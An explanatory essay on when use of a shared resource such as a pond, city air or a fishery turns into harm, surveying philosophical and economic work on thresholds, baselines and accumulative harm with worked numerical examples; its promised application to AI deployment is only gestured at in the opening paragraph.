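# When use of a shared resource becomes harm, and whether AI deployment has such thresholds

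## Shared resources, depletion and harm

A shared resource, which economists call a common-pool resource, is one that many parties draw on, where one party's use leaves less for the others and keeping people out is hard. Examples include pastures, fishing grounds and the air over a city. People often use such resources for generations without hurting one another, until further use begins to do damage. Economists, ecologists and philosophers have all tried to say where harm begins and whether it begins at a definite point. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because one automated visitor to a website, or one release of a powerful model, may do little harm by itself while many together do a lot.

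In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom distinguished a resource system, such as a fishing ground, a bridge or a mainframe computer, from the units that people take from it, such as tons of fish, crossings or processing time. Many users can share the system at once, but they cannot share a unit, since a fish that one boat lands is no longer available to the others. Any number of people can consult a weather forecast without depleting it, which is why economists class it as a public good rather than a common-pool resource.

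Ostrom's list of resource units includes the waste a stream can absorb in a year, so the capacity to absorb waste is a resource too. Suppose ten households drink from a pond and tip their waste into it, and the pond can absorb 100 units of waste a year. If one household tips in 30 units in January, only 70 remain for the rest of the year, though nobody's water is any worse. This is depletion, meaning use that reduces what is left of a shared resource, whether or not anyone is yet worse off. Direct harm means making an identifiable person or group worse off than a stated baseline, as opposed to leaving less for those who come later. The line between the two can be blurred. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick remarked that when people take unowned things for themselves, those who come later may face crowding and inconvenience well before the supply is gone.

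Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may coerce someone, by law or by the pressure of opinion, only to prevent harm to others. He left people free in conduct that affects only themselves, "directly, and in the first instance". Under this harm principle, the neighbours at the pond may not coerce the January household while its waste hurts nobody, but they may step in once it does.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) gave the best-known explanation of why people keep using a shared resource past its limit. He describes a pasture open to all, where for centuries war, poaching and disease keep the herds below what the land can carry. Once those checks are gone, each herdsman weighs adding one more animal. He would keep all the proceeds from selling it, worth nearly +1, but bear only a fraction of the −1 loss from overgrazing, which all the herdsmen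 share. If ten herdsmen share the loss equally, he gains about 0.9, so he adds the animal. The other nine do the same, and they all keep adding animals until the pasture fails. Read literally, these figures leave the group no worse off, because the gain of 1 equals the total loss. Ruin requires the total loss to exceed the gain, as it would once the cattle start to destroy the grass itself. The main reply from researchers who knew real commons, as Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues report in *The Drama of the Commons*, was that Hardin had confused common property, where users have rules about who may take what, with open access, where there are no such rules.

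Hardin treated pollution as the same problem, except that people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. The polluter bears a small part of the cost of his waste but would bear the whole cost of cleaning it up.

### Worse off than what?

Judging whether a household harmed its neighbours requires a baseline, meaning a situation to compare the outcome with. The choice of baseline can reverse the judgment. Immerman considers several possible baselines in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*.

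The simplest baseline is how things were before the action. In Immerman's counterexample, a doctor slows the decline of a patient with a worsening disease. The patient ends up worse off than before the treatment, even though the treatment helped. At the pond, a dry summer might foul the water in the same year that one household cuts its waste by half, and a before-and-after comparison would count the drought's damage as the household's. A good baseline has to hold such outside factors fixed.

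Most philosophers who work on harm therefore compare the outcome with what would have happened without the act. This handles the patient well, but it goes wrong when the agent would otherwise have done something worse. In an example Immerman takes from earlier writers, an enraged man chokes a philosopher, and would have dismembered him if he had not had some anger management training. On this comparison the choking did no harm, which is hard to believe. Likewise, a household that tipped a barrel of slops into the pond could claim to have harmed nobody because it would otherwise have tipped in a barrel of acid. Immerman proposes comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to the victim at all. He also considers a rival baseline, in which the agent does only the moral minimum. To apply that baseline to the pond, the households would first have to settle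 what they owe one another (perhaps ten units each), which is probably what they are quarrelling about.

Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, makes a broader objection in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that he would not have been. The pond may be such a case. Had one household held back in December, a neighbour might or might not have used the spare capacity, and there may be no fact about which. If Wingårdh is right, the most popular baseline fails in everyday cases as well as in strange ones.

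One way to work around the problem is to include the baseline in the question. The formal definition in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) takes a default action or policy as one of its inputs, and the default need not be "do nothing". On this approach, "Did the household do harm?" is incomplete until it specifies a default, as in "Did the household do harm, compared with keeping to ten units?" Two people who disagree about the first question may well agree about the second, though they still have to argue over which default is fair.

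### Four shapes of damage

Waste goes into the pond one unit at a time, and damage can depend on the total in four ways. The figure of 100 means something different in each.

The pond may have a sharp threshold, a level of total use at which one more unit causes a large jump in damage. For example, bacteria in the water might break down everything up to 100 units but die off at unit 101, making all ten households ill. Unit 101 does all the damage, and unit 102 does none because the bacteria are already dead. A limit can also be exact without a jump. If the pond absorbs 100 units and leaves the rest floating, each unit after that spoils a little more water. People call both kinds of limit thresholds, but exceeding the limit by one unit is disastrous only if there is a jump.

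Damage may instead rise from the first unit. Suppose each unit causes one more day of stomach trouble a year among the households. Unit 1 then does as much damage as unit 101, and there is no threshold at 100. This fits poorly with a principle Hardin drew from pollution, that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. He contrasted a lone frontiersman, whose waste the river cleaned and who had no neighbours to hurt, with a man who does the same thing in a crowded city. Hardin is clearly right when there is a sharp threshold, since the same act is harmless in January and ruinous in December. When every unit does equal damage, the harm from another unit depends on how many people drink from the pond but not on how much is already in it.

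If the boundary is vague, the pond goes from clean to foul, but there is no fact about which unit made the difference. Everyone agrees that the water is clean after unit 1 and filthy after unit 200. Somewhere around unit 101 people hesitate, and even a chemist who has measured the cloudiness exactly must still decide whether to call the water foul. This raises an ancient puzzle. If one more unit never turns clean water foul, then water with 200 units in it must be clean, which is false. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. So unit 1 is harmless, but there may be no definite answer about unit 101. A vague boundary differs from a sharp threshold that nobody has found yet, though the two are easily confused. If the bacteria die at some exact total between 80 and 120, more research can find it, whereas a vague boundary has no such number to find.

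Lastly, damage may rise smoothly, with somebody choosing where to set the limit. Let the total damage from *x* units be *x*²/100. Unit 1 adds 0.01, unit 100 adds 1.99 and unit 101 adds 2.01, with no jump at 100. But suppose that a household saves 2, measured on the same scale as the damage, by tipping a unit into the pond instead of carting it away. Each unit up to the hundredth then does less damage than it saves, and unit 101 does more, so the households have a reason to stop at 100. If a cheaper cart reduces the saving to 1, the limit falls to 50, although the pond has not changed. When the limit is 100, whoever tips in unit 101 breaks a rule but does only 0.02 more damage than unit 100 did. Hardin saw that someone must have the power to set such limits. A legislature cannot spell out every condition under which burning rubbish in the back yard is safe, so it leaves the details to officials,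 whom he thought especially open to corruption.

### Yearly limits, lifetime limits and limits on risk

The pond's limit of 100 units a year is a flow limit, which caps use per period because the resource renews. Ten households that each tip in ten units a year can continue indefinitely. If the waste were mercury, which no bacterium breaks down, and the pond could hold 1,000 units before the water became unsafe, the limit would be a stock limit, which caps total use. The households would reach it in ten years at 100 units a year and in twenty at 50, so slowing down would only postpone the harm.

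Ostrom's later essay *Reformulating the Commons* uses oil as its example of a nonrenewable resource and fisheries as its example of a renewable one. Exceeding a fishery's flow limit can do permanent damage, because heavy enough fishing destroys the stock that produces the fish. A bridge near its limit usually just gets congested, though Ostrom points out that traffic heavier than its engineers allowed for can destroy it too.

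A risk budget is a limit on the total probability of a specified harm, and separate activities each use up part of it. Suppose an old earth dam holds back a pond above a village. Each household's digging and blasting adds a small chance that the dam will give way. The households agree to keep the total chance below 1 per cent a year, and each may use about a tenth of that (adding the probabilities is accurate enough here because they are small). After nine households have used their shares, about nine tenths of the budget is gone, though the dam looks the same as it did at the start of the year.

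Waste can be measured in a water sample, but the risk of a dam failure cannot be observed beforehand, so the households must rely on somebody's estimate. If they exceed their 1 per cent limit tenfold and run a 10 per cent risk, the dam will still hold in nine years out of ten, and after a quiet year they may well conclude that they were careful. The households chose that limit, and nothing changes in the dam when they reach it. If they set it too high, the village may find out only when it floods.

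### Four questions

Asking the same four questions makes it easier to compare cases as different as a fishery and a software release: what is being used up, whether the limit is sharp or gradual, who knows where the limit is, and who is accountable for crossing it.

Some resource limits are harder to learn than others. Ostrom observes that herders and fishers learn the shape of their resource through long use and pass that knowledge on, whereas finding out the structure of a groundwater basin may take a large investment in geologists and engineers. She expects users to learn mostly by trial and error, and acknowledges that this involves real errors, including dams that wash out after the first heavy rains. Trial and error is tolerable where damage increases gradually, but where damage jumps at a threshold, users find the limit by crossing it. Even if the households knew everything about the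 pond, each would still have to guess what the other nine would do. Ostrom thinks this kind of uncertainty remains after the physical questions are answered.

Suppose ten households share a pond that dies if the total tipped into it passes a sharp threshold. One household tips in 40 units in January, eight tip in 7 each over the summer, and the tenth tips in 5, the last unit on New Year's Eve. The total of 101 passes the threshold and the pond dies, which raises the question of who is responsible.

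One answer is that the last user killed the pond, because nobody's water had suffered until the final unit went in that evening. But the tenth household used the pond least, and its fifth unit was the 101st only because of when it was added. Another answer is that all the users killed it, because it took all 101 units. But this holds households that stayed well within an equal share responsible alongside the one that took four times as much, and for waste that hurt nobody on the day they tipped it in.

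Asking what would have happened without each household does not decide between them. Without any one household's waste, the total would fall below 101, so each of the ten made the difference, the January household as much as the last. If every household instead tipped in 15 units, the total would be 150, and without any one of them it would still be 135. The pond would die whatever any single household did, so by the same test nobody harmed anybody. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's term "accumulative harm" covers such cases, in which many acts together do harm that no single act is sufficient to cause.

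Nozick met a version of this difficulty in John Locke's theory of property, which lets people take unowned things so long as they leave "enough and as good" for others. If Z is the first person to find nothing left to take, then Y, who took just before, wronged Z. But if Y was not free to take, then X had already wronged Y by removing that freedom, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to A, who took when there was plenty. Nozick thought a weaker reading of Locke could avoid this result, because Z may still be able to use what remains even though Z can no longer own any of it. Elsewhere he imagines a single owner who comes to hold the entire supply of something, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed everybody else's. He held that the first acquisition did not break Locke's rule by itself, but did so in combination with all the later transfers and actions. This resembles the answer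 that all the users caused the harm. But Nozick's example leaves only one owner to deal with, while any of the pond's ten households can agree that the combination was at fault and still decline to pay for the clean-up.

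## Air pollution: harm from many acts that each seem harmless

The exhaust from a city's traffic can make people ill, even though one car's exhaust does not. Joel Feinberg discussed this case in *Harm to Others* (1984), his book on what the harm principle allows the law to forbid, and it has become the standard example of accumulative harm. Kernohan, in *Rights against Polluters*, uses Feinberg's definition of such harm, under which no single person's action is sufficient to cause it. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, mention polluted air alongside climate change and grassland erosion, which all happen because many people emit, build or graze too much.

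Traffic uses up the air's capacity to dilute fumes. Wind and rain restore that capacity, so a limit on exhaust is a flow limit. Whether the limit is sharp depends on the substance. The body can clear small amounts of some pollutants, which cause illness only above a certain dose. For others, regulators often assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, in which case every car's exhaust does some harm. Suppose one driver's yearly exhaust gives each of a million residents an extra one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal illness. That driver causes an expected 0.001 deaths a year, and a thousand such drivers cause an expected one death a year. Drivers cannot observe these effects themselves, so they depend on specialists who compare illness rates across large populations.

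Feinberg's definition covers both kinds of pollutant. "Not sufficient to cause the harm" could mean that each of a thousand cars does a thousandth of the harm, or that each does none. Philosophers have argued for forty years about which description fits and whether the second is possible.

If the law may forbid only harmful acts, and no single car does harm, the harm principle seems to give no grounds for restricting traffic. Feinberg's solution is a public body that decides how much exhaust the air can take and gives out permitted shares. A driver who exceeds a share does wrong even though the excess alone makes nobody ill. Until somebody has set the shares, it is hard to say which drivers are doing wrong.

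Kernohan asks whether residents could instead claim a right to clean air. He thinks appealing to rights works well enough against a single polluter, such as one factory on a stream, but fails when the harm is both public and accumulative. He tests two kinds of theory. On H. L. A. Hart's will theory, having a right means controlling someone else's duty, by insisting on it or waiving it. On the interest theories of David Lyons and Joseph Raz, a person has a right when one of her interests is important enough to put others under a duty. Traffic is a hard case for both. No resident can waive a driver's duty on behalf of everyone who breathes the same air. And a resident's interest in healthy lungs does not obviously put a particular driver under a duty if that driver's exhaust makes no difference to her lungs. Kernohan concludes that pollution rules should aim to prevent harm to people's interests,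 without appealing to rights.

### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example that later writers often return to. A thousand torturers each turn a dial once. Each turn raises the current through a victim by too little for the victim to notice, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. Each torturer can say that the victim would have felt the same without him.

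Parfit thought that this excuse mistakenly assumes an act can be right or wrong only because of its own particular effects. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, quotes the principle Parfit proposed instead, that someone who harms no one can still act wrongly if the act belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm. Parfit supported it with the case of two assassins who shoot a man through the heart at the same instant. Either bullet would have killed him, so neither assassin made a difference, yet it seems absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Frank Jackson, however, holds that if both men are certain to shoot and act independently, neither shot is wrong taken by itself.

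Parfit also defended a more direct answer, that each torturer does harm the victim, but by an amount too small to notice. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts his conclusion but calls his three arguments for it highly questionable, partly because they treat pain as the model of all harm. It is hard to understand how somebody's pain could get worse without feeling any worse, so lung damage is a better model here. Exhaust can damage a resident's lungs slightly long before she is short of breath, and a doctor with good enough instruments could in principle measure the damage. Spiekermann considers a similar argument about the torture victim, who might watch the current rise on a sensitive voltmeter while feeling no change. He is sympathetic to it, but points out that we must then explain why an act is wrong if nobody experiences any of its consequences.

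Jonathan Glover suggested dividing up the harm, so that if it takes a hundred acts to make a detectable difference, each act causes a hundredth of the harm. This gives wrong answers when more people act than the result requires. Suppose five rescuers save 25 people whom four could have saved, while a stranger whom the fifth could have saved dies elsewhere. On Glover's arithmetic each rescuer saves five people, so the fifth did better by joining in than by saving the stranger, even though the other four would have saved all 25 without help.

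### One chance in twenty-five

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) writes as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, and asks how such a person can condemn an act that makes no difference. He tries to show that no special principle about groups is needed.

In Kagan's pollution case, a factory has a chimney so tall that its poison spreads over a huge area, and nobody breathes in more than one molecule from that factory. One molecule seems to make no difference to anyone's health, but there are thousands of such factories, and many people fall ill. Kagan argues that some molecule probably does matter. If a person stays healthy up to a certain number of molecules and falls ill at the next, then one molecule triggers the illness, though nobody knows which factory it came from. Each owner therefore takes a small chance of doing serious harm.

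He works out the size of that chance with a simpler example, a shopper buying a chicken from a factory farm. He assumes that the suffering of one farmed chicken outweighs the pleasure of eating it. The butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about 25, so most sales change nothing, but one in 25 causes another 25 chickens to suffer. A shopper who does not know the running total has a 1/25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 chickens. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement after each sale. This holds for any crate size *T*, because the shopper has a 1 in *T* chance of causing *T* chickens to suffer.

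Kagan then corrects his own story. Whether a shopper makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on being 25th, because if the 25th shopper had walked past, the next one would have set off the order instead. If exactly 150 people buy chickens, each of them makes a difference, because 149 sales would have led to five crates instead of six. If 67 people buy, none of them does, because 66 sales would still have led to two crates. For a shopper who has no idea of the total, there is one chance in 25 that it is a multiple of 25, so the expected harm is still one chicken.

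In general, suppose *n* acts together do harm *B* and a smaller good *g*, and one of the acts triggers all the harm. Each act contributes *g/n* of the good and has a 1/*n* chance of causing *B*, so its expected harm, *B/n*, is greater than its good. If there are several triggers, each does less harm but an act is more likely to hit one, so the result is much the same.

Kagan admits in a footnote that most acts condemned in this way turn out well. Twenty-four of every 25 shoppers enjoy their chicken and cause no suffering. He says only that a consequentialist condemns such acts, and avoids calling them forbidden. Expected harm is therefore a good guide for somebody deciding whether to pollute, but it does not show that a given polluter harmed anyone, which a court awarding damages would want to know.

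### When people know how far off the trigger is

As Kagan acknowledges, the calculation depends on the shopper knowing nothing useful about the total. He imagines a trustworthy group of chicken enthusiasts calling the shopper to say that new orders go out after every 25 sales and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The shopper would be the 67th buyer, so the expected harm is zero. Kagan agrees that a consequentialist then has no objection, unless the purchase encourages other people to buy. He thinks such calls are rare.

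Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks that people are usually in something like this position. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and gives the rest to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next, so sale number 18,001 would trigger 5,000 extra shirts. For one purchase to add an expected extra shirt, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of making the difference. Given his usual sales, the chance is far smaller. It shrinks as sales fall further below the trigger, while the number of extra shirts stays at 5,000.

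Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain the same kind of slack. Some meat always expires in a wholesaler's locker or on a supermarket shelf and becomes dog food. Ranchers who lease public grazing land tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, regardless of how one shopper affects the price of beef. Even if the buffers are small, the chance that one purchase affects production is tiny as long as people can rely on buffers at every stage. Nefsky, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, likewise doubts that, for many products, one purchase more or less makes a difference.

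A driver on a windy day is much like Richard's customer. Pollution over the city is well below any level that would trigger illness (if the pollutant has such a level), and anyone can tell that from the forecast. On a still winter day, pollution may be close to that level. Cities that restrict driving only when they expect smog treat the same trip as harmless on one day and dangerous on another, which makes sense if what matters is how close pollution is to the level that triggers illness.

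Richard Chappell, a firm defender of the expected-harm approach, has two replies. The first is that a tiny chance of a huge effect may still have a large expected value. He makes this point in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), responding to Julia Nefsky's doubt that expected value helps when a person has only an extremely small chance of making a difference, or a chance of making only a tiny one. He later called overlooking this point the rounding-to-zero fallacy. The point is correct, but it does not answer Budolfson, who claims that the chance falls much faster than the effect grows.

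The better reply, in Chappell's *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), is that a real buffer absorbs the effect of a group's acts as well as an individual's. If Richard sells about 15,000 shirts, a thousand extra buyers together also change nothing. They have no more reason not to buy as a group than each has alone, so what one person should do doesn't conflict with what the group should do. This reply works only for groups smaller than the buffer. Suppose 5,000 people are each thinking of buying a shirt, and Richard would print more if they all did. If each expects about a quarter of the others to buy, each can be nearly certain of making no difference. The group then has a reason not to buy, but its members individually have almost none, which is the problem Budolfson began with.

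### Harm without a trigger

Kagan's calculation also needs a trigger. Kagan argues that the torture case must contain one, even though no single turn of the dial seems to make a difference that the victim can feel. Suppose the victim is asked at every setting, "Are you in pain?" At setting 0 the answer is no. If each setting felt exactly like the one before it, the answer would still be no at 1,000. But at 1,000 the victim is in agony and answers yes, so at least one turn must change how the victim feels. The change may be slight. For example, the victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

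Nefsky replied that some outcomes shade into one another with no exact boundary, so that no single additional act makes the difference. Spiekermann shows how this could be true of the victim. At some setting, the victim says for the first time that it hurts, but also says that the pain feels just as it did one step earlier. Kagan takes this to show that the two settings feel different. Spiekermann thinks it does not show this, because "feels the same as" need not carry over from one pair to the next. A series of paint samples can run from green to orange in steps so small that no neighbouring pair looks different, though the ends obviously do. Kagan had anticipated this objection. He allowed that settings 66 and 67 might be impossible to tell apart directly, while only 67 feels different from no current, and he was willing to call that a felt difference. They disagree about whether an experience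 can change in a way that a person could never detect by comparing it with the one before.

In *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, Vance accepts Nefsky's description and the odd conclusion that follows from it. In his version of the case, no torturer causes any harm, the torturers together cause severe harm, and there is no fact about when the pain got worse. The pond with a vague boundary had the same structure.

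Nefsky's description fits the effects of dirty air that people see and smell, such as haze. It does not fit much of the harm, because whether somebody dies, or how much scar tissue she has in her lungs, does not depend on whether she can tell two sensations apart. In one version of Kagan's pollution story, the particles are not poisonous and only turn the sky grey, and no single particle makes a visible difference to anybody. This is the strongest pollution case for harm without a trigger, but a grey sky is one of the less serious harms of pollution.

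Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2005 that going for a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car, just for fun, does no harm, even though the harms of climate change include deaths. According to Vance, burning a gallon of fuel increases the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by about the same proportion as one drop from an eye-dropper increases a flood a metre deep over an area more than 40 times the size of Vatican City. Sinnott-Armstrong and Ewan Kingston later argued that dangerous climate change is an emergent property, one that a large collection has but its parts do not, just as one molecule of oil is not slimy and plucking one hair does not make a man bald.

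Chappell rejects this argument in *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020). Adding a molecule to a large amount of oil can plainly make the whole slimier, even though one molecule is not slimy by itself. Ice is also emergent. Scientists have found that it takes at least 275 water molecules to form ice's crystal structure, so the 275th molecule can make the difference. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong also thought it implausible that one molecule of oil in an engine could reduce the chance of a breakdown by 1 in 10^25. Chappell agrees about the first molecule, but says that some later ones must then reduce the chance by much more to account for the oil's total effect.

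In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) he calls this mistake the first-increment fallacy, which is to look at the first unit in a series, see that it does nothing, and conclude that no unit does anything. The arithmetic behind his charge is older. Budolfson quotes Allan Gibbard, who made the same point in 1971 about people who cheat when there are limits on the use of gas. Let *H*(*k*) be the harm when *k* people cheat. Then

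*H*(*n*) − *H*(0) = [*H*(1) − *H*(0)] + [*H*(2) − *H*(1)] + … + [*H*(*n*) − *H*(*n* − 1)].

The middle terms cancel, so the brackets on the right add up to the total on the left, and their average is that total divided by *n*. If the total is large, the brackets cannot all be zero. Finding that the first cheat does no harm therefore shows only that some of the others do more than the average.

The equation holds if there is a definite amount of harm at every step, which Nefsky denies for vague outcomes. Chappell thinks the vagueness is usually in the words. "Bald" and "grey" are vague, but a head has an exact number of hairs and the sky has an exact brightness. His argument seems right for greenhouse gases, since floods and deaths are definite events, and the atmosphere already contains so much carbon dioxide that burning another gallon of fuel is nowhere near the first increment. The estimates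 Spiekermann cites also support this. A flight from London to New York emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per passenger and does damage worth tens of dollars. A short drive does much less damage, but it is hard to see why it would do none.

### Wrong because of the group

Vance thinks the Sunday drive would be wrong even if it did no harm. Sinnott-Armstrong had described four people pushing a car over a cliff with someone trapped inside. Three could manage it, so a fifth person who joins in makes no difference, but joining in is clearly wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong's explanation was that the fifth person intends harm, whereas a Sunday driver does not. Vance changes the example so that everyone is pushing only for exercise, while knowing what will happen to the passenger. Joining in still seems wrong. He concludes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to take part in a group activity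 whose combined harm is severe if one foresees the harm and could stay out with little sacrifice. A pleasure drive meets all these conditions. Driving a sick child to hospital does not, because refusing would be too great a sacrifice.

Sinnott-Armstrong offers a counterexample. In a crowded airport, so many people are talking that some passengers don't hear announcements and miss their flights. A man says, fairly loudly, "I wish everyone would be quiet." Sinnott-Armstrong thinks he has done nothing immoral. Vance replies with a worse version of the case. The noise will drown out an urgent message to a passenger carrying a kidney for a transplant, the staff have handed out leaflets saying that harm is likely, and the man has read one. Vance thinks this man should keep quiet. Many readers will agree, but perhaps mainly because of the leaflets, since ignoring a specific warning seems careless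 in itself. Vance also says that the duty weakens as the harm becomes less serious or less certain.

*Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn, 2023) places pollution in a wider class of harms. A harm is essentially aggregative when uncoordinated acts combine to produce it and the result is worse than all the wrongful harm traceable to the individual acts. This can happen because there is a threshold, because each act is insignificant, or because several different kinds of act have to combine. Gentrification is another example. No single affluent newcomer drives up the rents or closes the old shops, and none seems to do wrong by moving to a cheaper area. These harms leave nobody to hold responsible afterwards and nobody with a clear duty to act differently beforehand. Kahn is mainly concerned with the missing duty.

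Parfit suggested requiring restraint from the smallest group that could prevent the harm. Kahn tests this with a lake into which twenty people release chemical A, thirty release B and forty release C. The three chemicals combine, in any amounts, to produce a gas that kills six people. The twenty who release A are the smallest group that could prevent the deaths, so Parfit's rule requires only them to stop. But if even one of them carries on, the six people still die, and in any real society one of them probably will. The rule also seems unfair to the twenty, who have done nothing different in kind from the other seventy. Where each act is insignificant, the rule can't be applied, because there is no exact number of people whose restraint would be enough.

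She prefers a rule, based on Nefsky's work, that people should hold back when a serious harm is likely but uncertain, acts like theirs would be among its causes, and enough restraint of that kind could help prevent it. Under this rule, all ninety people at the lake would have to stop. That is a greater burden, but the rule can still work if some people ignore it, at least when there is some room for error. (The lake has none, since a few people releasing each chemical are enough to cause the harm, so Kahn's own example does not show this advantage very well.) The rule can also allow exceptions. A city that keeps petrol and diesel cars out of the centre to protect people with asthma can exempt drivers with physical disabilities, as long as there are not so many exemptions that the air gets bad again.

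Kahn regards individual restraint as only a stopgap. She thinks that in the longer run people have a duty to help set up, reform or support institutions that can prevent the harm, for example by joining a political party or putting pressure on a government. Governments can divide the burden more carefully than a moral rule can, make people comply, and choose one scheme where several would work. This is close to Feinberg's regulator, but Feinberg requires drivers only to stay within their permitted shares, and Kahn also requires them to help create the body that sets those shares. She leaves open whether the duty to organise falls on the people who contribute to the harm, those best able to organise, those who benefit, or everybody.

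### Judging an early user

Hardin held that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. Most of the tests in this debate depend instead on where total use will end up, which a person may not know even if they know that the limit is far off today.

Suppose a household tips 40 units into the pond in January, and the pond dies if the year's total reaches 101. The household knows only that the other nine will tip in between 50 and 149 units in total, with every total in that range equally likely. Its 40 units make the difference if the others' total falls between 61 and 100, which is a 40 per cent chance. For a household that tips in 5 units, the range is 96 to 100, a 5 per cent chance. So the household that uses eight times as much does eight times the expected harm, regardless of which went first. Comparing expected harm is clearly better than asking who made the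 difference, which treated all ten households alike.

But if the January household has good reason to think that the others will never go above 50, its waste can bring the total to 90 at most, and its expected harm is zero. The first-increment fallacy does not apply, because Chappell's argument in *Emergence and Incremental Impact* depends on nobody knowing how much is already there, and he accepts that early units may carry much less risk than later ones. All this assumes that the damage jumps at a threshold. If every unit does equal damage, the date makes no difference.

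A test based on sets of acts depends on whether the household can foresee that the group will do harm. If it expects the others to fill the pond by autumn, its 40 units belong to the harmful set even though the water was clean when they went in. If carting the waste away is cheap, tipping it into the pond is wrong under Vance's principle. Ignorance would be a weak excuse, since Vance thinks people have at least a minimal duty to find out what their actions contribute to.

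Kahn discusses an early user who walks alone through a valuable wilderness that thousands of walkers would destroy. She may go if she reliably knows that the others will not come. Kahn's rule also leaves people free to act when the harm is certain to happen whatever they do, which gives the early user too much freedom. A household that is sure its neighbours will ruin the pond by December could tip in as much as it likes in January. Spiekermann reaches a similar verdict about the last torturer, who finds 999 buttons already pushed and may as well push his own. That verdict is easier to accept because nobody can change what the other torturers have done. In January the other households have not yet decided, and the first household could still try to persuade them.

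On Feinberg's approach, the date matters because it determines whether the households have already agreed on shares. If they have agreed on ten units each, the January household breaks the agreement with its eleventh unit, however clean the water is. If they have not, it has broken no rule. Others can then ask it, at most, to hold back where the risk is serious and to fulfill Kahn's other duty, which is to help the households agree on shares before the pond gets close to its limit.

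## A fishery: taking more than the stock can replace

A fish stock renews itself by breeding, so the amount that boats can safely take depends on how many fish they leave behind. Biologists often describe this with a formula called logistic growth. If *N* is the weight of fish in the stock, *K* the largest stock the waters can support and *r* the growth rate of a very small stock, then each year the stock adds

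*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*).

A fish stock grows slowly when few fish are breeding and stops growing when it runs out of food or space. Growth peaks when the stock is half of *K*, where it equals *rK*/4. With *K* = 1,000,000 tonnes and *r* = 0.4, the peak is 100,000 tonnes a year.

If boats take 90,000 tonnes a year from a full stock, the stock shrinks and its growth speeds up until, at about 658,000 tonnes, it adds as much as the boats remove and stays at that size. Growth also equals the catch at about 342,000 tonnes, but that balance is unstable. A stock slightly below it adds less than the boats take, so it shrinks, adds still less, and eventually disappears. Whether the stock can sustain this catch therefore depends on its size.

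At a catch of 110,000 tonnes a year, the stock never stabilizes. Even when natural growth is fastest, the stock loses 10,000 tonnes a year, and a full stock is gone in about forty years. For almost eighteen of those years, it is between 600,000 and 400,000 tonnes and shrinks by no more than 14,000 tonnes a year, which is easy to miss in a stock that size. The last 200,000 tonnes are gone in under three years.

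A yearly catch at the limit of 100,000 tonnes leaves a stock of half a million tonnes, while a yearly catch of 100,001 eventually leaves none. But the one extra tonne a year would take about 5,000 years to finish off the stock. In practice, how long the boats keep overfishing matters more. If they have been taking 110,000 tonnes a year and cut back to 90,000 in year 30, the stock recovers. If they wait until year 35, the stock has fallen below 342,000 tonnes and the same cut comes too late. For the stock to recover, they would then have to take less than about 80,000 tonnes a year.

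Suppose 110 boats take 1,000 tonnes each. Any one of them could stay in port for good and the stock would still collapse, as the pond did when every household tipped in 15 units. It is also hard to identify a last user in a fishery, because the boats fish side by side for decades, and the catch in year 5 did as much to bring the stock down as the catch in year 33. Kahn makes a similar point about sheep in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*. Because sheep breed, a herder mostly decides which lambs to keep, and nobody adds the one animal that ruins the pasture. She also rejects blaming the herders as a group, because they have no common aim or way of making decisions together. But she refuses to call the ruined pasture a misfortune, since people caused it.

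### Costs before the collapse

The example so far assumes that boats land the same tonnage however scarce the fish become. Usually a boat catches less when there are fewer fish, and these smaller catches do damage well before any collapse. In 1951 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) report in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* that lobster landings there had not risen for years, although the numbers of fishermen and traps had grown substantially. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced most of what people call depletion or overexploitation to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, the surplus over costs that the owner of good farmland can collect. Nobody owns the fishing ground, so new boats keep arriving until the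 surplus is gone.

Suppose each boat catches a thousandth of the current stock each year. Lindroos's lecture slides, *One-player game*, give the level at which the stock settles as *K*(1 − *qE*/*r*), where *E* is the number of boats and *q* is the share of the stock that each boat catches. With the same *K* and *r* as before, each extra boat lowers that level by 2,500 tonnes.

| Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Catch per boat | Total catch |
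|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 800,000 | 800 | 64,000 |
| 160 | 600,000 | 600 | 96,000 |
| 200 | 500,000 | 500 | 100,000 |
| 320 | 200,000 | 200 | 64,000 |

With 100 boats, each catches 750 tonnes a year. If one more joins, each catches 747.5 tonnes, and the fleet's total rises by only 497.5 tonnes because the original 100 boats lose 2.5 tonnes each. The total catch at that point is about 75,000 tonnes, far below its peak. Even the second boat to arrive reduces the first one's catch by 2.5 tonnes a year.

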